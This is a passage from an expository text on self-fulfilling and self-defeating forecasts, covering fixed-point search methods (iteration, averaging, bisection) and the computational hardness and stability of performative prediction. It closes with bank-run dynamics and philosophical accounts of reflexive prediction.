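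A forecast of 0 fills the road, with a 98 percent chance of congestion, and a forecast of 1 nearly empties it, with a 2 percent chance. Since f falls steadily, it crosses the diagonal only once, at 0.5. The slope there is −2, so iteration doubles small errors and flips their sign. From 0.6 it gives

0.310, 0.821, 0.071, 0.969, 0.023, 0.978, 0.021, 0.979,

and from then on it alternates between about 0.02 and 0.98. More computing doesn't help. The forecaster ends up switching between two forecasts that are each wrong by about 96 percentage points, when the correct one was only 10 points from the start.

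The direction of each correction is right, since a forecast of 0.6 is indeed too high, but the correction is too large. An obvious repair is to move only part of the way:

new p = (1 − t)·p + t·f(p),

where t is the weight on the new value. Averaging leaves the fixed points where they were, because the right-hand side equals p exactly when f(p) = p. It does change the slope at a fixed point, from s to 1 − t(1 − s). With s = −2 and t = 1/3, the new slope is 1 − 3/3 = 0, and the error disappears almost at once. Starting from 0.6, where f is 0.310, the first average is (2/3) × 0.6 + (1/3) × 0.310 = 0.503. The second is 0.5000 to four decimal places.

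### How much weight to give the new value

We could choose the weight 1/3 because we knew the slope at 0.5. A forecaster usually doesn't know the slope, but a bound on the steepness of f is enough to choose a weight that works. Suppose |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L·|p − q| for all p and q, where L may now be larger than 1. *Fixed Point Iterations for Real Functions* (Borwein and Borwein, 1991) proves that averaging on an interval converges from any start if the weight t stays below 2/(L + 1) and the weights don't shrink so fast that their sum is finite. For the congested road L is 2, so any constant weight below 2/3 works.

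With t at or below 1/(L + 1), the sequence also moves in only one direction. *Some extensions of Krasnoselskii's fixed point result for real functions* (2022) states this as Hillam's theorem. If the current value p is a distance d below the next fixed point z, then f(p) is at most L·d above z, so the gap between p and f(p) is at most (L + 1)·d. Each step covers a fraction t of that gap, which is at most d, so the sequence can reach z but not pass it.

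The same paper extends the theorem to functions on the entire number line, which can include price forecasts. The sequence then either converges to a fixed point or goes to infinity, and it goes to infinity only if there is no fixed point further in that direction. In the earlier example where the price always ends up a dollar above the forecast, averaging with t = 1/3 raises the forecast by a third of a dollar at every step. A forecaster who sees the sequence heading to infinity should probably search in the other direction before concluding that there is no answer.

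If even L is unknown, the weights can shrink over time. *A theorem on mean-value iterations* (Franks and Marzec, 1971) proves that using weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on always leads to a fixed point for any continuous function from a closed interval to itself, even if the function has several fixed points. With these weights, each new trial value is the plain average of the starting value and all the responses so far. On the congested road, starting from 0.6, the next two trial values are 0.455 and 0.4997.

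That speed is partly luck, since the second weight happens to be the ideal 1/3. Near the bank's fixed point at 0.9, the nth step removes only 0.36/(n + 1) of the remaining error, so each further decimal place takes roughly 600 times as many steps as the one before. Ordinary iteration gains a decimal place there about every five steps.

This method cannot be guaranteed to converge at any particular speed in general. Sipoș (2020), in *Rates of metastability for iterations on the unit interval*, points out that convergence can be arbitrarily slow even for sequences that only move in one direction. Sipoș gives a weaker guarantee. For a stretch of any length the forecaster chooses, Sipoș can compute in advance a step number by which the sequence will have stayed almost still for that long, though it may start moving again afterwards. A forecaster should therefore judge progress by the gap f(p)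 − p more than by how little the last few values have changed.

Averaging also resembles what some learning algorithms do. If a forecaster scored by the Brier score sees many outcomes and adjusts p slightly to reduce the penalty, treating the outcomes as if p did not affect them, the adjustment is a multiple of f(p) − p. Oesterheld and colleagues derive a similar formula for other proper scoring rules. A later section covers systems that drift to fixed points in this way.

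Averaging helps when a reaction is too strongly self-defeating, but not when it is too strongly self-fulfilling. It can't find the bank's 0.6, for example, because with s = 1.225 the new slope is 1 + 0.225t, which exceeds 1 for every positive weight t.

The general results also hold only for forecasts of a single number. Borwein and Borwein construct a reaction on a disc, where each point could represent a forecast of two quantities. The reaction turns every announced point 60 degrees around the centre and pushes it outwards, so the centre is the only fixed point. With weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sequence ends up circling the centre at one third of the disc's radius. With a constant weight of 1/2, it circles at about 0.69 of the radius. They prove that no choice of weights works for every continuous function on such a region. For milder reactions, *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator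 Theory and Applications* includes a convergence result for averaging with several quantities when f never moves two forecasts further apart.

### Bisection

When the forecast is a single number, the forecaster can turn the previous section's one-number existence proof into a search that doesn't use slopes. The forecaster starts with two values at which the gap has opposite signs, evaluates f at their midpoint, keeps the half of the interval where the gap still has opposite signs at the ends, and repeats.

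Here is a search on the bank's curve that begins with the bracket from 0.3 to 0.8, where the gaps are −0.054 and +0.021.

| Bracket | Midpoint | Gap at midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.55 | −0.0118 |
| 0.55 to 0.8 | 0.675 | +0.0146 |
| 0.55 to 0.675 | 0.6125 | +0.0028 |
| 0.55 to 0.6125 | 0.58125 | −0.0043 |
| 0.58125 to 0.6125 | 0.596875 | −0.0007 |

The bracket is narrowing around 0.6, the fixed point that iteration and averaging both miss. Each halving requires one evaluation, and ten halvings shrink a bracket by a factor of 1,024. A search over the whole range from 0 to 1 can therefore locate a fixed point to about three decimal places in ten halvings, however steep the curve is.

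A bisection search over the whole range won't normally find 0.6, though. It starts with a positive gap on the left and a negative gap on the right, and every halving preserves that order, whereas the gap around 0.6 goes from negative to positive. Starting from 0 and 1, bisection tests 0.5, finds a negative gap, keeps the lower half and ends at 0.1. If the forecaster had split the range at 0.7 instead, the gap would have been positive and the search would have ended at 0.9.

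So the bracket determines the answer here, just as the starting point did for iteration. At this bank, starting from 0.5, the middle of the range, leads to the calm forecast under all three methods, but nothing about the bank makes 0.5 a better starting point than 0.7.

A forecaster who wants to find every fixed point has to search inside the range, because checking only its two ends can miss some. The gap is negative at both 0.5 and 0.95, for example, yet two fixed points lie between them. A bound on steepness helps again. If f changes by at most L times the change in p, the gap changes by at most L + 1 times that change, so a gap of size d at some p rules out any fixed point within d/(L + 1) of that p. At the bank, the gap of 0.054 at 0.3 rules out everything between about 0.276 and 0.324. After enough evaluations, only small intervals around the fixed points remain, and the forecaster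 can search each one.

Bisection relies on continuity. In Hudson's intensive-care unit, where the risk drops from 90 percent to 20 once the forecast passes 70, the bracket shrinks around 0.7 even though there is no fixed point there. A forecaster can detect the mistake by checking the gap between risk and forecast, which stays near +0.2 on one side of the threshold and −0.5 on the other, however narrow the bracket becomes.

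### A forecaster that simulates itself

All these methods treat the announcement as a number to vary. A forecaster that instead tries to model the world in full detail may get stuck in an infinite regress. To predict what drivers will do, it needs to know which forecast they will hear. That forecast will be its own, so it simulates itself, and the simulated forecaster simulates another copy for the same reason.

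A real machine that simulates itself has to stop at some depth, because it can't run a full copy of itself with computing power to spare. Suppose the innermost copy returns a default value p₀. The copy above it computes what would happen if p₀ were announced, and returns f(p₀). The next copy up returns f(f(p₀)). With n layers above the innermost copy, the final forecast is the result of iterating f n times from p₀, even if no one intended to use iteration.

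The result therefore has all the weaknesses of iteration, and nobody chose the starting point. At the bank, twenty layers above a default of 0.59 give a forecast of 0.135, while the same number above 0.61 give 0.858. On the congested road, with a default of 0.6, ten layers give 0.979 and eleven give 0.021. A slightly larger memory could change a confident prediction of a traffic jam into an equally confident one of an empty road, and both would be wrong.

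Solving f(p) = p avoids the regress because drivers react to the published number and don't see the calculation behind it. The forecaster can therefore simulate their reaction to any number without also simulating itself, then search over p with any of the methods above.

A cruder shortcut is for the forecaster to replace the inner copies with the assumption that whatever it publishes will be accurate. Any forecast consistent with that assumption must satisfy the same equation, f(p) = p. In the bank example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all satisfy it, so the assumption ends the regress but doesn't select an answer.

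## How hard is the search with many quantities, and does randomising help?

A forecast of a single number can be wrong in only two directions, too high or too low, which is why bisection needs so few evaluations. With several numbers, the gap between outcome and forecast is a vector, and its direction doesn't generally show which half of the space of possible forecasts contains a fixed point. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since three probabilities rounded to the nearest percentage point have about a million combinations and ten have about 10²⁰.

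Predictive models often involve far more than ten numbers. A bank that scores loan applicants chooses the parameters of a formula that turns an applicant's records into a forecast, rather than choosing each person's forecast separately. Those parameters have to be right for data that they help to create.

### From a forecast to a model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues write θ for a model's list of parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when an institution uses that model. They call D the distribution map. It plays the same role as the reaction function f but covers more, because a model can change people's features as well as their outcomes. For example, an applicant who knows how the bank scores people may close a credit line to look safer.

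Institutions usually respond to shifting data by retraining. They use a model for a while, collect the resulting data, fit a new model and start again. Write

G(θ) = the model with the lowest expected loss on data from D(θ).

Retraining replaces θ with G(θ), then with G(G(θ)), and so on. A model is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ, so that retraining returns the same model. If the model is a single number and the loss is squared error, the best number for any data is the average outcome. G then equals f, and retraining is repeated substitution.

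In a one-parameter example adapted from a biased coin in the same paper, a bank has two equally common types of borrower, coded X = 1 and X = −1, and forecasts that a borrower will default with probability 1/2 + θX. Higher forecasts lead to higher interest rates, so the true probability is 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.25θX. The best model for data produced under θ therefore has parameter 0.2 + 0.25θ. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and 0.2656, and approaches the stable value of 0.2667. At that value, the riskier type defaults 76.7 percent of the time, as forecast.

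### The ratio ρ

Whether retraining converges depends on three quantities.

- **Sensitivity, L.** If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most L·d. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which someone would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness, β.** The gradient of the loss is its slope with respect to each parameter. If a data point moves by some distance, the gradient changes by at most β times that distance.
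- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss, as a function of the parameters, is shaped like a bowl, and γ is the least curvature it has anywhere. A loss with γ = 0 can have flat stretches.

The ratio is ρ = Lβ/γ. Changing the model by a distance d shifts the data by at most L·d, which changes the average gradient by at most Lβ·d. If the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most Lβ·d/γ, or ρ·d. When ρ is below 1, retraining is therefore a contraction. It converges from any start to the only stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most ρ.

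Retraining needs a curved loss as well as weak feedback to converge reliably. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a loss yθ, which is linear in θ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y is a small multiple of the deployed θ, say 0.001θ. If the deployed θ is positive, so is y, and the best model for that data is −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, and the best model becomes 1. Retraining alternates between the two forever, however weak the feedback, although θ = 0 is stable.

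The condition ρ < 1 is hard to meet in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that squared loss and log loss, the two most common losses in machine learning, are not strongly convex for each data point. The loss for one applicant stays the same under any change of parameters that doesn't alter that applicant's forecast. An institution can raise γ by adding a penalty for large parameters, but this also moves the stable model away from the one that fits best. If doctors or teachers act on a cut-off, the data change abruptly when a forecast crosses it, so no finite L exists.

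### Just above 1

Retraining can fail when ρ is above 1, but a stable model may still exist. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that one exists whenever L is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded, convex set. A better method might then find it.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that no efficient method is likely to find a stable model in general. Finding even an approximately stable one is PPAD-complete when ρ is barely above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. The standard picture is an enormous network of one-way paths that never merge. A searcher is given the start of one path and a rule for taking each step. The path must end somewhere because the network is finite, but walking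 to the end may take exponentially many steps. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and finding a Nash equilibrium is one of them.

Nobody has proved that these problems have no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. One reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists comes from cryptography. In 2022 Bitansky and colleagues showed that PPAD is hard if learning with errors and iterated squaring are both hard, as cryptographers assume.

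### Turning any fixed-point problem into a forecast

The core of the hardness proof is a way to build a forecasting problem from any continuous function T that maps a closed, bounded, convex set to itself.

1. The forecaster announces a list of numbers x from the set, and the outcome is a list z of the same length. The loss is half the squared distance between x and z, for which β and γ are both 1.
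2. People react so that z = (1 − λ)x + λT(x), where λ is a small positive number.
3. The best forecast for a fixed outcome z is z itself, so G(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x).
4. Therefore G(x) = x exactly when T(x) = x.

Any method that finds stable forecasts also finds fixed points of T, so finding stable forecasts is at least as hard as finding those fixed points. A small weight λ keeps the feedback mild. If T changes by at most K times the change in its input, G changes by at most 1 − λ + λK times that change. Because β and γ are 1, ρ has the same bound. With K = 10 and λ = 0.001, ρ is at most 1.009.

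This mildness means the answer must be more precise. The gap G(x) − x is only λ times the gap T(x) − x, so with λ = 0.001 the forecaster must make the gap for G a thousand times smaller than the gap they would accept for T. The closer ρ is to 1, the more precise an answer must be before the hardness result applies to it.

The previous section used the same averaging formula to make a search converge. Here the averaging is part of how people react, and it brings ρ close to 1 without making the fixed point easier to find.

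Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem remains PPAD-complete even when the reaction is very simple, with each outcome a weighted sum of the forecasts plus a constant. The difficulty comes from requiring each forecast to lie between 0 and 1. An outcome in this construction can fall outside that range, in which case the best permitted forecast is 0 or 1. If the forecaster knew which forecasts ended at 0, which at 1 and which in between, only linear equations would remain, and computers solve large systems of those easily. But with 20 forecasts there are about 3.5 billion such patterns.

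Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't rely on any unproved belief about PPAD. Suppose the forecaster can learn about the reaction only by submitting a model x and seeing G(x). In the worst case, the number of submissions needed then grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even for a fixed and fairly crude accuracy. This follows from a bound that Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 for fixed points in general. For d quantities, where d is at least 3, finding a point with a gap of at most ε can require at least

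c·((1/ε − 10)·M)^(d−2)

evaluations, where c is a constant and M measures how steeply the gap can change. With ε = 0.05 and M = 1, each extra quantity multiplies the bound by ten. In the constructed forecasting problem, seeing G(x) reveals T(x) and nothing else, so the forecaster gains no advantage over someone searching for a fixed point of T directly.

### Where the search is still easy

When ρ is at most 1, the gap does show where to look. If x* is stable and G never moves two models further apart, then G(x) is at least as close to x* as x is, so x* lies on G(x)'s side of the plane halfway between x and G(x). Evaluating G near the centre of the remaining region therefore rules out roughly half of it, as in bisection. Anagnostides and colleagues use a procedure of this kind, the ellipsoid method, to find an approximately stable model in time that grows polynomially with the number of parameters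 and the number of digits of accuracy.

Retraining can be much slower. At ρ = 0.999 it may need about 6,900 rounds to reduce an error by a factor of a thousand, and at ρ = 1 it may cycle forever. The ellipsoid method works in both cases and also tolerates a ρ slightly above 1, by an amount of order ε⁴ for accuracy ε. A 2025 algorithm by Diakonikolas tolerates an excess of order ε, but its running time grows polynomially with 1/ε instead of with the number of digits of accuracy. The hardness result also begins at an excess of order ε, which leaves little room for improvement.

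Above that point, the problem is PPAD-complete, so no efficient method is known that handles every reaction, though any particular reaction may still be easy. The hard cases encode difficult computations in the way people respond, and there is no obvious reason why depositors or voters would behave like that. The bank-run curve has a ρ of about 1.245, and bisection solves it in seconds. A central bank forecasting three quantities could search a grid if its model of the economy were fast enough. If each outcome depends only on its own forecast, a forecaster can solve for each quantity separately, even when there are a thousand of them.

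The search is also manageable when reactions are purely self-fulfilling. Suppose a forecaster announces the chance of a run at each of 1,000 linked banks, and raising any forecast never lowers the chance of a run at any bank. The forecaster can start with every forecast at 0 and repeatedly replace the forecasts with the resulting probabilities, rounded down to a whole percentage point. No forecast falls, and each round before the last raises at least one forecast by a point or more. The process therefore stops within about 100,000 rounds, with every forecast less than a percentage point below the true probability.

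However, each further decimal place can multiply the number of rounds by ten. Fixed points of functions that never decrease are called Tarski fixed points. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) suggests that high precision will continue to require a lot of computation when there are many quantities.

### Models without regret

Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness results by looking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. With a mixture, the institution draws a model at random from a list each time it makes a prediction, and people respond to the prediction they actually receive. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

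To find such a mixture, the institution deploys a model θₜ in each round t and then observes a data point zₜ. After T rounds,

Regret(T) = total loss of θ₁, …, θ_T − total loss of the best single model in hindsight.

Both totals use the same data z₁, …, z_T. An algorithm has no regret if Regret(T)/T shrinks to zero whatever the data, even if an opponent chooses each zₜ after seeing θₜ. Many ordinary learning methods have this property. For convex losses, gradient descent with shrinking steps has regret of order √T. For strongly convex losses, refitting the model each round to all the data so far has regret of order log T.

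Farina and Perdomo prove that if an institution runs any no-regret algorithm and then draws uniformly at random from the T models it produced, the mixture is stable to within Regret(T)/T. The mixture's disadvantage against any rival model is the average, over the T rounds, of the expected difference between the loss of θₜ and the loss of the rival on data from D(θₜ). The institution sees one draw, zₜ, from each D(θₜ), and the difference in losses at zₜ equals the expected difference plus an error that averages zero, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The observed differences add up to at most Regret(T), so the mixture's disadvantage, averaged over the draws of zₜ, is at most Regret(T)/T.

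The argument makes no assumption about how people respond. A no-regret algorithm works even against an opponent who sees each model and picks the worst possible data, and a reacting public can't be worse than that. The table compares known results for single stable models and stable mixtures, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Single stable model | Stable mixture after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
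| ρ below 1 | exists; error of order 1/T | within order 1/T |
| ρ above 1 by a fixed amount | PPAD-complete to find | within order 1/T |
| Convex loss, any response | may not exist | within order 1/√T |
| Squared or log loss, any response | may not exist | within order 1/T |

The same proof covers several forecasters who influence the same data, such as competing navigation apps. If each runs a no-regret algorithm, none could have done better with a single fixed model on the data they jointly produced. Earlier results required the forecasters' combined influence to be small, which becomes harder to satisfy as their number grows.

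### Both sides of a threshold

In the earlier example, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, and the forecaster announces 0.49 or 0.51 with equal chances. The squared error is always 0.51², or 0.2601. Half the outcomes are ones and half are zeros, so the best single forecast on the same data is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable to within 0.0101, the difference between the two errors. If the two forecasts lie a distance a on either side of 1/2, this difference is a + a², which the forecaster can make as small as desired but never zero.

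Mixing 0 and 1 works much worse. The forecast is then completely wrong every time, so the squared error is 1 and the shortfall is 0.75. Both mixtures have an average forecast of 0.5 for an event that happens half the time, so comparing averages wouldn't distinguish them.

Retraining on only the latest outcome produces the bad mixture, since it alternates between 0 and 1. Retraining on all past outcomes produces a good one. If the forecaster starts at 0.5 and always announces the average outcome so far, the forecasts are

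0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.429,

and they close in on 1/2. An institution that discards its old data after each deployment may therefore be causing the instability it is trying to correct.

### How many deployments?

A forecaster who can't simulate people's reactions has to deploy each model to learn its effects. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a large social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. With a convex loss, the no-regret method needs on the order of 1/ε² deployments to reach stability to within ε.

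Their faster method starts from a new proof that stable mixtures exist. The proof uses a game between an institution, which picks a mixture, and a critic, who picks a rival model. The critic wins the amount by which the rival beats the mixture on the mixture's own data. If the critic chooses first, the institution can deploy the rival itself, and the critic wins nothing. For convex losses, the minimax theorem implies that the order of moves doesn't matter, so some mixture keeps every rival's advantage as close to zero as the institution likes.

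The algorithm then works like bisection in many dimensions. Each deployment gives an estimate of the average gradient, which rules out part of the remaining parameter space, and a final calculation assigns weights to the models tried. For d parameters, the algorithm needs about d·log(1/ε) deployments. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a model with 10 parameters and an accuracy of 0.01 needs about 50 deployments instead of 10,000. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better when ε is below 1/d. But for a model with a million parameters at the same accuracy, d·log(1/ε) is several million, so the older method is better.

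If ρ is at most 1 and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, the institution can average the parameters of the models in this mixture to get a single stable model, so it doesn't need to randomise.

These guarantees require a convex loss, or at least a loss for which a no-regret algorithm exists. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss, 1 − (z − θ)², for which every mixture does worse than some rival by at least 1/4. This loss is lower the farther the forecast θ is from the outcome z. If the outcome always equals the forecast, for example, the forecaster always does as badly as possible, while a fixed forecast of either 0 or 1 would have done better. The loss is artificial, but neural networks' losses are also non-convex in their parameters, so the theorems don't automatically cover them.

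### Calibrated forecasts under feedback

Perdomo had already found an efficient way to make randomised forecasts that are calibrated however people respond, provided the forecasts influence outcomes but not features. As before, a check multiplies each forecast's error by a weight and averages the results. Here the weight c(x, p) can depend on the person's features x as well as on the forecast p. For example, a weight of 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else tests whether forecasts for smokers are right on average. Forecasts that pass every check in a collection are called multicalibrated with respect to that collection.

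One suitable algorithm is K29, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005. For each new person and each possible forecast p, it adds up the errors of past forecasts, giving more weight to cases where the person was similar to the new one and the forecast was close to p. A positive total means that similar forecasts have tended to be too low, and a negative total means they have tended to be too high. The forecaster announces a p for which the total is zero, or 1 if the total is positive for every p, or 0 if it is negative for every p.

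Whatever the outcome, the new error then can't reinforce the accumulated errors. Their total size grows at most like √T, so the average error shrinks like 1/√T. Each step is easy because the forecaster solves an equation about past errors, which are known, rather than f(p) = p, where the reaction f is unknown. The total in that equation varies continuously with p, so bisection is enough.

Finally, the forecaster saves the prediction rule from each of n rounds and picks one at random for each new person. For ten checks and a million past cases, Perdomo's bound implies a 95 percent probability that every check is off by at most about 0.012. The weights must be continuous in p, but the reaction can be discontinuous at any point.

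Perdomo also proves that forecasts that pass the checks are stable against a set of rival models under squared loss, if the checks include suitable weights based on those models. Farina and Perdomo's result on regret extends this to other losses and to models that change people's features. A later section covers calibrated forecasts that explain none of the variation in outcomes.

### What randomising gives up

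In the threshold example, every forecast in the stable mixture is wrong by 0.51. The mixture counts as stable only because the test compares it with constant forecasts. A rule that replaced 0.49 with 1 and 0.51 with 0 would have had no error on the same data. If the test included such rules in the comparison, no mixture would pass it here.

Game theorists make a similar distinction. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player could gain by switching to one fixed strategy. In a correlated equilibrium, no player could gain even by using a rule that replaces each recommended strategy with another. The stricter condition can make the search hard again. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) shows that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where each player can have an enormous number of strategies even though the game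 has a short description.

A stable mixture can also be poor when a perfectly correct forecast exists. On the previous section's disc, announcing the centre would be exactly right, and the reaction turns every other point 60 degrees and pushes it outwards. If the forecaster instead announces the average of all past responses, the forecasts end up circling the centre at a third of the radius. With squared error, this is a no-regret method, so the mixture of those forecasts is stable. But in the long run each response lies two thirds of the way out and 60 degrees further round, so each forecast misses by about 58 percent of the radius.

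Randomising also causes practical problems. Two students with identical records may receive different forecasts, and if a school's cut-off falls between those forecasts, only one student gets extra help. A district that scores thousands of students can expect its errors to balance out across them. But a central bank that publishes one inflation forecast gets a single draw from the mixture, and these theorems don't limit how far that draw may be from the truth.

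## What does it mean for a self-fulfilling forecast to be stable?

If a newspaper prints a 60 percent chance of a run at the example bank, the forecast is correct. Whether it is also stable depends on which of two meanings of "stable" we use.

A forecast is performatively stable, in the sense the previous section defined for models, if it is the best forecast for the data it brings about. A forecast is dynamically stable if, after a small disturbance, repeatedly announcing and revising the forecast leads back to it.

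### Two tests of the same number

The performative test holds the outcomes fixed. Suppose a newspaper announces 0.6 for a thousand banks like the one in the example, and 600 of them have runs. Under the Brier score, a forecast of p applied to the same thousand results would have had an average penalty of

(p − 0.6)² + 0.24,

which is lowest at p = 0.6. The newspaper has no reason to regret its number. If it had announced 0.3, about 246 banks would have had runs, and a forecast of 0.246 would have scored better on those results.

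The same argument works for any strictly proper scoring rule. If announcing p leads to runs with frequency f(p), then f(p) is the only report that scores best in hindsight, so p is best only if p = f(p). As Oesterheld and colleagues note, a forecast is then performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. All three of the bank's fixed points are therefore performatively stable.

Which announcements are performatively stable depends on the score. Under the penalty |p − y|, which isn't proper, the best report in hindsight is 1 if more than half the banks have runs and 0 if fewer than half do, and all reports tie if exactly half do. At this bank the performatively stable announcements would be 0, 1 and about 0.52, and none of them is a fixed point.

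The dynamic test lets the outcomes respond to each revision. By the slope rule, 0.1 and 0.9 pass and 0.6 fails. Suppose the newspaper starts at exactly 0.6 and then each year publishes the previous year's frequency of runs. Among a thousand banks, chance alone typically moves the number of runs by about 15, so the second forecast will be off by about 1.5 percentage points, and the feedback then moves later forecasts towards 0.1 or 0.9. If the newspaper instead printed 0.6 every year regardless of the results, its forecast would stay correct indefinitely.

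### A threshold for rumours

Depositors can also revise their expectations without a newspaper, for example by watching the queue outside the bank. Merton's 1948 story about this is set in 1932 at the fictional Last National Bank, which is flourishing and holds much of its money in forms that it can pay out quickly. One Wednesday the bank's president notices two dozen factory workers queuing at the counters, although their payday is usually Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. The queues frighten other depositors into joining them, and the bank fails.

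In the example, let p be the chance of a run that depositors expect. In each round, they revise p to match the chance of a run that their current expectations produce. If a rumour raises p from 0.1 to 0.55, p falls to 0.22 after ten rounds. If the rumour raises p to 0.65 instead, p keeps rising and reaches 0.83 after ten rounds. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are therefore stable forecasts, and a rumour must push expectations across the threshold of 0.6 to move depositors from one to the other.

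This threshold doesn't depend on how quickly people revise. Depositors who revise only part of the way each time reach the same outcome more slowly. On the congested road, by contrast, smaller revisions were enough to make 0.5 stable.

The distances from the threshold also determine how much trust a forecast needs to have a lasting effect. Suppose depositors in a panic expect a run with probability 0.9, and a newspaper prints 0.1. If they give the newspaper a weight w and their old expectation a weight 1 − w, they now expect 0.9 − 0.8w. This is below the threshold of 0.6, so the panic ends, if w is above 0.375. If depositors at a calm bank expect a run with probability 0.1 and the newspaper prints 0.9, they now expect 0.1 + 0.8w. This is above 0.6 only if w is above 0.625, so on this curve a weight of 0.5 is enough to end a panic but not to start one.

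### Small changes and sudden jumps

So far the bank's circumstances have stayed the same. Suppose now that bad news raises the chance of a run by a small amount h at every forecast, so that the reaction function becomes f(p) + h. The correct forecast moves from p* to p* + d, where

p* + d = f(p* + d) + h ≈ p* + s·d + h,

and s is the slope of f at p*. Subtracting p* and rearranging gives

d ≈ h/(1 − s).

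The factor 1/(1 − s) is a multiplier, equal to 1 + s + s² + … when s is between −1 and 1. The news adds h directly, depositors' reaction to that increase adds s·h, their reaction to the second increase adds s²·h, and so on.

The multiplier is about 1.7 at 0.1, where the slope s is 0.4, and about 2.8 at 0.9, where s is 0.64. Bad news that shifts the curve up by one percentage point therefore raises the calm forecast from 0.1 to about 0.118 and the alarming one from 0.9 to about 0.925. The formula gives 0.117 and 0.928 because it treats the curve as a straight line. Self-defeating reactions reduce the effect of news. In the commodity market with price 12 − 0.5P, the slope is −0.5 and the multiplier is two thirds, so extra demand that shifts the price line up by a dollar raises the correct forecast by only 67 cents.

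At 0.6, the slope of 1.225 gives a multiplier of about −4.4. Because 0.6 is the threshold for a run, the negative sign means that bad news lowers that threshold. After bad news worth one point, a rumour only has to push expectations past about 0.557 to set off a run.

Larger amounts of bad news bring the calm forecast and the threshold together.

| Bad news h | Calm forecast | Threshold | Alarming forecast |
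|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 0.054 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| above 0.054 | none | none | 1.00 |

At h = 0.054 the curve touches the diagonal at 0.3 without crossing it. Its slope there is 1, so the multiplier is infinite. Any more bad news lifts the curve above the diagonal there, leaving 1 as the only fixed point. A change in the bank's position too small to notice can therefore raise the correct forecast by 70 percentage points.

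The first four points of bad news raised the calm forecast by only nine points, so a forecaster who extrapolated from them would miss this completely. A slower return to calm after small scares gives some warning. With no bad news, 40 percent of a small disturbance remains after each round of revising, but at h = 0.04 about 72 percent remains.

Removing the bad news doesn't undo the jump. With h back at zero, the alarming forecast of 0.9 is still a dynamically stable fixed point, so expectations settle there. The alarming forecast disappears only when good news has lowered the whole curve by about 0.022 from where it began, which makes that forecast merge with the threshold at about 0.77. The correct forecast then drops to about 0.07. Between those two limits, the forecast depositors believe depends on the bank's recent history, just as attendance did at Bouchaud's restaurant.

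### When is a fixed point a prophecy?

A correct prediction of a comet's return is also a fixed point, so a self-fulfilling forecast has to meet some further condition.

Merton's definition requires an initially false belief that leads to new behaviour, which then makes the belief true. The Last National Bank was solvent and, in Merton's telling, would have survived for years without the rumour. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because the person who spread the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right all along.

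It isn't always clear what "initially false" means. Biggs gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It may make no sense to ask whether the crowd was really peaceful before it met the police. Biggs therefore allows beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". An arbitrary belief is one that could have been different and would then have created a different reality. If the police had shown restraint, for example, the crowd would have dispersed.

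Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved wrongly think their belief merely reflects the facts. This excludes driving on the left in Britain, since drivers know they do it because everyone else does. But it also excludes a bank run by depositors who all know that the bank is sound and withdraw only because they expect the others to. The requirement suits a sociologist studying prejudice, where the misunderstanding helps sustain the belief. It is less useful to a forecaster, since the chance of a run is the same whether or not depositors understand what is causing it.

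Philosophers of science have had a parallel debate about "reflexive" predictions, which affect the events they describe. Roger Buck's 1963 article used the example of an economist who forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never arrives. As Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, explains, Buck counted a prediction as reflexive only if it met four conditions:

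1. Its truth or falsity would have been different if its publication status had been different.
2. That status was necessary for people to hold the beliefs that mattered.
3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if it had been published.
4. Something about its publication or the consequences was abnormal or unexpected.

In 1973 George Romanos replaced this list with a single condition, that the way someone formulates or spreads the prediction is a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, objects that Romanos took "causal factor" to mean something sufficient for the outcome. A published prediction could be sufficient to ruin a bank that was going to fail anyway, but it would be odd to call that prediction self-fulfilling.

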